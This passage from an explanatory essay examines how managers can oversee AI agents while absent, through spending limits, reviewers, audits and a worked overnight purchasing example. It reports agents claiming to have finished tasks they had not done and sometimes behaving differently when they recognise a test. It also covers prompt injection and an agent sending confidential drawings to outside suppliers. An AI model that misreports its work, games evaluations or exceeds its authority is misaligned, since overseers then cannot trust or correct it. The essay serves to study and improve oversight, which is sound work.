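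One of its examples is a business trip to London. The user asks the agent to book everything, and the agent first proposes terms: flights on given dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total of up to $4,000, and 24 hours to finish. If the agent then finds that the trip will cost $4,300, it has to ask her. It may not assume she would agree and exceed the limit, even if prices are rising while it waits. This gives the agent less freedom than the stationmaster who stabled the horse had. If she hasn't replied when the 24 hours run out, the agent treats her silence as a refusal and stops.

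The limits on cost and time go into a structured record, so the surrounding software can check and enforce them. This could provide the physical control that Eisenhower lacked over his commanders, because a payment system can block spending above $4,000 whatever the agent decides. Other limits are harder to enforce, because no simple program can determine, for example, whether an email is a reasonable step towards booking a hotel. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models in its products did not yet fully follow the document.

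The document also warns against drawing a scope too narrowly. If the agent has to ask the user to confirm trivial actions, the user may get into the habit of confirming everything, as seems to have happened to the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new text adds guidance on using past conversations and other context to work out what people want. This gives agents something closer to mission command, with a purpose to serve as well as limits to obey. But the change may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates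 Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Users do not always know what their agent may do without asking. In July 2026, Milco, a Claude Code user, complained that the agent kept starting work he had not asked for. In *Proceed Without Asking*, he reports that he traced this to an instruction built into the program. The instruction said that the user was not watching and "cannot answer questions mid-task", although Milco was at his keyboard and willing to answer. The agent was therefore to go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the request, and stop only for destructive ones or a real change of scope.

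When he asked the agent on his work account whether it had this instruction, it answered no. That may have been true, since the program seems to add the instruction only under certain settings. He found it by searching the program file himself. This is one user's report, and it does not show how many people's agents received the instruction.

The instruction is reasonable when the user is absent, because it lets work continue and holds back the actions that would be hardest to undo. But it had the agent assume the user was absent without checking. Milco replaced it with an instruction that the user is watching, and that the agent must ask him about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. This suits someone who wants to work closely with the agent. But programming involves many such decisions, and if the agent follows his rule strictly, Milco may soon have as many questions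 to answer as the captain of the Fitzgerald would have had calls.

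## Which arrangements carry over to AI agents

Milco's agent could ask him about almost nothing or almost everything, and neither setting suits a manager who wants to hand over some work and go home. Researchers, companies and programmers disagree about whether such a manager should focus her limited attention before the agent starts, while it works, or when she gets back.

### Five positions on overseeing agents

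One position is that a person should approve each consequential act. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call for human attention just before changes that are hard to reverse, when the agent is very uncertain, and when an act affects people other than the user. They consider timing most important, because even a carefully read request for consent is too late if the agent has already made the payment or sent the message.

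In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) doubt that approving single acts can be the main safeguard for an agent that handles dozens of items an hour. In their example, an agent manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would object to that pattern but could not see it in any one refusal.

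They therefore want her to write down four things before the agent starts: its purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did, revises the document and repeats the process. She can still step in while the agent works, under the conditions she set beforehand.

Anthropic and OpenAI let an AI reviewer handle most approvals in place of the user. Their main argument is that people get tired and miss things, while an AI reviewer is not affected by fatigue. Anthropic's reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

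Many developers and governments also favour giving an agent narrow powers at first and widening them as it proves reliable. Zhu and Cai call their version "justified delegation" in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). They would widen an agent's powers only where evidence shows that its authority has limits, somebody will detect its failures, the system can recover safely, and people keep a suitable degree of control. They warn against taking this evidence from a popular benchmark that measures how long a task an AI system can complete half the time, with length based on how long a person would need. Even if an agent scores eight hours, a manager can't assume it is safe to leave it alone for that long, and most jobs need a much higher success rate than 50%.

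The last position is that agents should slow down enough for people to follow them. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, meaning output per hour, from pace, meaning how that output is spread over time. An agent can work at full speed on most of a job and then pause before a decision that much of the later work will depend on. If it instead chooses a software component and builds on it overnight, a developer who dislikes the choice must either accept it or discard the night's work. Pausing too early doesn't help either, because the developer may not yet know enough to choose. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. It draws on a review of 20 sources about slow software development, most of which assume that people write the code themselves.

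The programmer Mario Zechner created a framework that the agent OpenClaw uses, and Willison (2026) thinks this gives his views weight. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) advises people to limit the code an agent writes each day to what they can review. If a programmer can properly read 400 lines an hour and has three hours a day for it, her limit is 1,200 lines. A team of agents can write 20,000 lines in a few hours, which would take her 50 hours to read.

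One firm could combine all five positions, and their proponents mostly allow for this. They disagree most about what to do when people don't have enough attention to check the agent's work. Zechner would slow the agent to a person's speed, while Anthropic would have something as fast as the agent do most of the checking.

### How AI agents differ from human subordinates

Arrangements for absent executives depend on facts about people that nobody usually needs to mention. Several of these facts don't hold for software.

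The most obvious difference is speed, since an agent may finish doing damage before anyone presses the stop button. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible.

Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 clerks has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, independently of the others. On average one clerk gets it wrong, and the other 99 may notice. If 100 identical agents receive the same rule and the same information, they may well all read it the same way. In the extreme case, they all read 99 rules out of 100 correctly and all misread the other one. The average number of mistakes is the same, but all the agents make them on the same rule, so no colleague notices. Zhu and Cai list such correlated failure as one drawback of using several agents.

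An agent has no career or reputation to protect. Zechner observes that a person who keeps making the same error eventually learns or loses his job, whereas an agent repeats it until somebody notices and writes an instruction against it. Economists usually worry that a subordinate has his own interests, while Baum and colleagues worry that training has given an AI agent dispositions that differ from what the user asked for. A bonus or a threat of dismissal would not correct those dispositions.

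A manager can ask a human subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. Baum and colleagues point out that a good conversation with an AI agent doesn't guarantee a lasting change in its behaviour, and that the agent has no professional upbringing or unwritten knowledge of the firm. Its training may have covered what purchasing managers generally care about, but it won't take into account that the owner fell out with a particular supplier ten years ago unless somebody tells it.

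Anyone who can get an agent to read their text can try to give it orders through prompt injection. People fall for forged letters too, but an attacker who finds wording that fools one copy of an agent can use it on all the others.

In other ways, AI agents are easier to oversee. Software can record an agent's every command, message and payment, while the Hudson's Bay Company had to rely largely on what people chose to report. But a log helps only if somebody can act on it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which controls they clearly described.

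| Control | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| How the agent's access to tools works | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to repair the damage | 2 |
| How an affected person can object | 1 |

Companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. Still, the difference is large, which suggests that developers have given more thought to recording actions than to stopping or correcting them. An agent's own account can't replace the log. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks that, according to the system's records, they had not completed.

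An agent can do much of its work on an isolated copy. A developer can give it a copy of the company's software, let it run overnight, and accept or discard the result in the morning. This works for software and documents, but not for a phone call to a customer.

Finally, a firm can rehearse the executive's absence. It can put an agent in charge for thousands of simulated nights, with invented emails, breakdowns and suppliers, which would be impossible with a human deputy. If the agent makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent trials, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of serious mistakes is below about one night in 1,000, provided the real nights resemble the staged ones. That condition is hard to meet, because the agent may recognise a test and behave differently, and attackers will try things the firm never staged. The firm also needs to test each new version of the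 model, because the old version's results may not apply to it.

### When an agent should ask

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models an agent and an executive who each know something the other doesn't. In one version, a chief executive with no technical training supervises an agent that proposes to rewrite part of the company's login software. The agent has read the code and knows whether the change would cause failures. The executive doesn't know this, but she knows how much such failures would bother her, which the agent can only guess. The agent can go ahead or ask, and if it asks, she can let it continue or stop it.

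Suppose a safe change is worth 430 to her, a faulty one costs her 840, and stopping the change is worth nothing either way. She thinks that 30% of such changes are faulty. Without further information, she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

If she treats the agent's request as a routine prompt, she therefore approves it. Asking means a loss of 100 in time and interruption. An agent that expects her to approve anyway has no reason to accept that loss, even when it knows the change is faulty. It goes ahead without asking, and she loses 840.

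The result changes if both understand that the agent asks only about changes it knows to be faulty. The request itself then tells her about the danger, and she stops the change. The agent still has to allow for the possibility that she would have wanted the change despite the failures. Let *b* be the chance that she would want to stop it, *H* the harm avoided, *v* the cost of her review and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

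*b*·(*H* − *v*) > *c*.

If *v* is zero and *b* is above 100/840, or about 12%, the agent should ask. It doesn't matter how common faulty changes are, because the agent already knows about this one.

Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, for instance by keeping them scarce. Stopping a faulty change saves 840 and stopping a safe one loses 430, so an executive who cannot tell them apart should stop every change the agent asks about only if there are fewer than about two safe changes for each faulty one. If 97% of permission prompts concern harmless actions, there are about 32 harmless prompts for each real alarm.

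When an executive is absent, the agent has to wait longer for an answer. If waiting until morning raises *c* from 100 to 500, the agent should ask only if *b* is above about 60%. An agent that sees a 50% chance of the executive objecting would therefore go ahead with a change it knows to be faulty. A deputy who answers within ten minutes could bring *c*, and so the threshold, back down.

In the model, the agent shares the executive's goal and knows when an action is harmful. A real agent may have a different goal or fail to recognize harm. An agent that wrongly believes the user has consented, as Anthropic's reviewer sometimes did, would also see no reason to ask.

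### What would have to replace the human parts

A human stand-in offers independent judgment, knows the organization, and can be held responsible. An AI reviewer doesn't fall ill, and software can send it every request from the first minute of an executive's absence, which avoids the Pentagon's confusion over who was in charge. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems, so a firm would do better to use a model from another developer, along with simple programmed checks.

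The reviewer cannot take responsibility either. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who delegates to an agent must answer for what it does by explaining and justifying the instructions she gave, even when she was not at fault. A British minister similarly answers for her officials' decisions. The firm therefore needs a named person to answer for the reviewer, and a human deputy for decisions too serious to leave to software.

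Standing orders carry over best, though among people they depended on obedience. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design in which developers specify an application's permitted behaviour in advance. Separate software checks the agents' actions against this specification and pauses at set points for a person's permission, so the limits don't depend on any agent's self-restraint. Such software can add up spending, but it cannot easily detect that a week of refusals has been unfair to students.

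Stated aims are harder to transfer. Moltke could write short orders because his officers had trained together for years. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes an attempt to do something similar by training a model. It acknowledges the benefits of clear rules but mostly explains what Anthropic wants the model to weigh. Anthropic hopes the model will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself and to act well where they fail. Such training can give every customer's agent the same general education, but each firm still has to write down its own priorities and some difficult past cases.

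The firm can then test whether its stated aims affect what the agent does, more directly than any army could test an officer. Baum and colleagues use a condition called tracking, under which an agent tracks a reason only if changing the reason would change its behavior. The head of the research group could run her agent twice on copies of the same week's mail, first telling it to put students before journalists and then the reverse. If it declines the same meetings both times, her stated aim has no effect.

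Holding people accountable after the fact works partly because they fear punishment. An AI agent has no future income to lose and no money to pay a fine, so the prospect of an audit does not deter it. An audit can still improve how the next case is handled, and this is easier with software because one corrected instruction can reach every copy at once. Any penalty has to fall on people or organizations, such as the firm that uses the agent or the developer that supplied it. Baum and colleagues argue that both may be fully responsible for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

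The firm also has to keep the agent's actions reversible until the audit is finished, for instance by delaying payments for a day. The manager can then ratify or disavow an order while it can still be undone.

Rules that treat silence as approval assume that the executive has seen the request and had time to object. An agent can inadvertently send more requests than a manager can review, so silence should mean no for anything hard to undo. This default wastes less with an agent than with a person, because the agent draws no wages and can prepare the rest of the work while it waits. The software that handles requests can also record whether the manager has opened each one and limit how many are pending at once.

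### A purchasing agent overnight

Suppose a factory's purchasing manager is away from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. while a night shift works, and an AI agent buys parts in her absence. The sums in this example are invented.

| Proceed | Prepare and hold | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices, ask for quotes and draft orders | Any order above £200, or from a new supplier | Change a supplier's bank details |
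| Order returnable parts from approved suppliers, up to £200 an order and £2,000 a night | Anything the firm could not return | Sign a contract, or pay outside the firm's payment system |
| Cancel its own orders before the supplier ships them | Cancel an order that somebody else placed | Change its own limits or records |

For anything in the middle column, the agent does all the work except the last step, so the manager can decide quickly in the morning. The payment system enforces the limits. The £2,000 total prevents the agent from getting around the £200 limit by splitting orders. As in the spending model, the manager should set this total lower if she expects the agent to disagree with her more often.

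The agent's power to buy expires at 8:30 a.m. If the manager's train is late, the agent can only prepare orders after that time, so a longer absence does not give it more authority.

The night-shift supervisor acts as deputy. She can approve held orders of up to £5,000 and can switch the agent off. The agent phones her only if waiting until morning would stop production, so she knows something is wrong when it calls. An expiring discount is not a reason to call, because a supplier can set any deadline it likes. If she doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the agent phones one other named person. If he doesn't answer either, the agent treats the request as refused.

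A pump seal fails at 11 p.m. A replacement costs £3,400, and a courier can deliver it by 6 a.m. if the firm orders it before midnight. The agent prepares the order and phones the supervisor, who approves it at 11:10. At 1 a.m. an email that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details and asks for immediate payment. Even if the agent believes the email, it cannot change the bank details. At 3 a.m. another supplier offers £1,800 off a £9,000 order until 6 a.m. The agent holds the order past the deadline, so the firm loses the discount.

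If nobody had answered the call about the seal, production would have stopped. Unlike the stationmaster in the case of the horse, the agent has no general power to act in an emergency, because anyone who can email it could invent one.

In the morning the manager reads every held order, everything the supervisor approved, and 10 of the agent's 40 small orders, chosen at random. Her sample has a 70% chance of including at least one bad order if four of the 40 are bad, and a 25% chance if only one is. She checks the orders against bank and delivery records instead of relying on the agent's summary.

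Several features of this audit follow Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The manager sees the night's orders in a single list, which makes it easier to notice ten orders from the same supplier. The firm sometimes adds a fake bad order to check whether she finds it. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against letting people oversee work they benefit from. The supervisor benefits from having parts, so the manager reviews every order the supervisor approves.

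The manager's control is uneven by the three tests of real authority. She can change the outcome of any held order that the supervisor has not already approved, but she can affect the 40 small orders only through the limits and instructions she wrote beforehand. She may not learn what the agent did until 14 hours later, but she learns it from records the agent cannot alter. She can return the small parts, and she can lower the limits before she next goes home.

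### A failure that gets through

Asking for quotes is in the first column because it costs nothing. One night the agent needs a price for a custom bracket and sends the drawings to six approved suppliers, as a human buyer might. The drawings show an unannounced product, and one of the six also supplies the firm's main competitor.

Every control worked as the firm intended, but the agent still sent confidential drawings to suppliers. It spent no money, so it reached no limit and had no reason to phone anyone. It placed no order, so the audit has nothing to sample. The manager could not have stopped it, may never find out, and cannot undo the disclosure. If 30 of the firm's factories run the same agent, several may send out drawings in the same month.

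The firm can move sending drawings to the middle column and add outgoing messages to the morning audit. Staged nights might have revealed the problem earlier, but only if whoever wrote them had thought about secrecy as well as money. Baum and colleagues describe a similar case where the research leader's agent forwards unpublished manuscripts to several people. Each person has a plausible reason to see one, but together the messages spread confidential work far more widely than she would accept. Baum and colleagues expect inspection to reveal such gaps, so some harm will usually happen before anyone writes the missing rule.

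### Whether authority survives only on paper

Sceptics think that even a well-designed arrangement will decay. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice at taking over as machines do more. A purchasing manager who no longer compares prices will gradually forget what parts should cost. After six months without a problem, she may still initial the list every morning but only glance at it. If the developer also trains the agent on her approvals, the agent may learn to produce summaries that are easy to approve.

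Good records could make this worse. Shi and DiFranzo worry that firms will treat them as a substitute for accountability and leave users to find errors when it is too late to intervene. Baum and colleagues accept that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control, but argue that their requirements make the illusion easier to recognise, even if they don't rule it out. They think a high-risk system should not be used until someone can meet those requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* adds the practical objection that effective oversight may cost so much that an agent is no longer worth using.

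The sceptics' case is strongest against the morning audit. The tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations found the work boring, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But Mitchell and colleagues argue largely from research on older automation and early findings about chatbots, and they did not study people who supervised agents for months. Their argument also applies less to the £2,000 cap, which the payment system enforces however tired the manager is. She could lose track of what the agent buys and still limit how much it spends, as long as she sometimes reconsiders the cap.

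An experiment could measure how much authority managers keep. Sixty factories would adopt the purchasing agent for six months. In 30 of them, chosen at random, managers would do the buying themselves one day a week, since Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice to preserve skills. Managers at the other 30 would rely on the agent every day.

In the fifth month, head office tells half the managers in each group, again chosen at random, to put reliable delivery ahead of low prices, but doesn't tell the agents. If these managers have real authority, they will change the agents' instructions or reject unsuitable orders, and their factories' purchases will soon differ from the others'. If nothing changes, the managers' views no longer affect what the firm buys, even if they still sign off on it. This applies the tracking test to the whole arrangement, including the manager, not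 just the agent.

The researchers would also plant one harmless bad order a week in each factory's morning list. With 30 factories in a group, that gives 120 planted orders per group in four weeks. They would need about 100 in each period they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share that managers catch, and somewhat more because the same manager's results tend to be alike. Some of the planted errors should involve no money, like the drawings.

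Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions, and review afterwards in software development. If the purchasing experiment included more factories, it could make the same comparison and show whether a pause catches errors that a morning audit finds too late.

If the managers caught fewer planted errors over time but purchases still followed their new priorities, they would still control policy but would have lost control of individual orders. A firm might accept that for filters and seals but not for confidential drawings. If purchases did not follow their priorities either, the sceptics would be right about this design. If both results were better where managers still did some of the buying themselves, the firm would have a reason to keep paying for work the agent could do.
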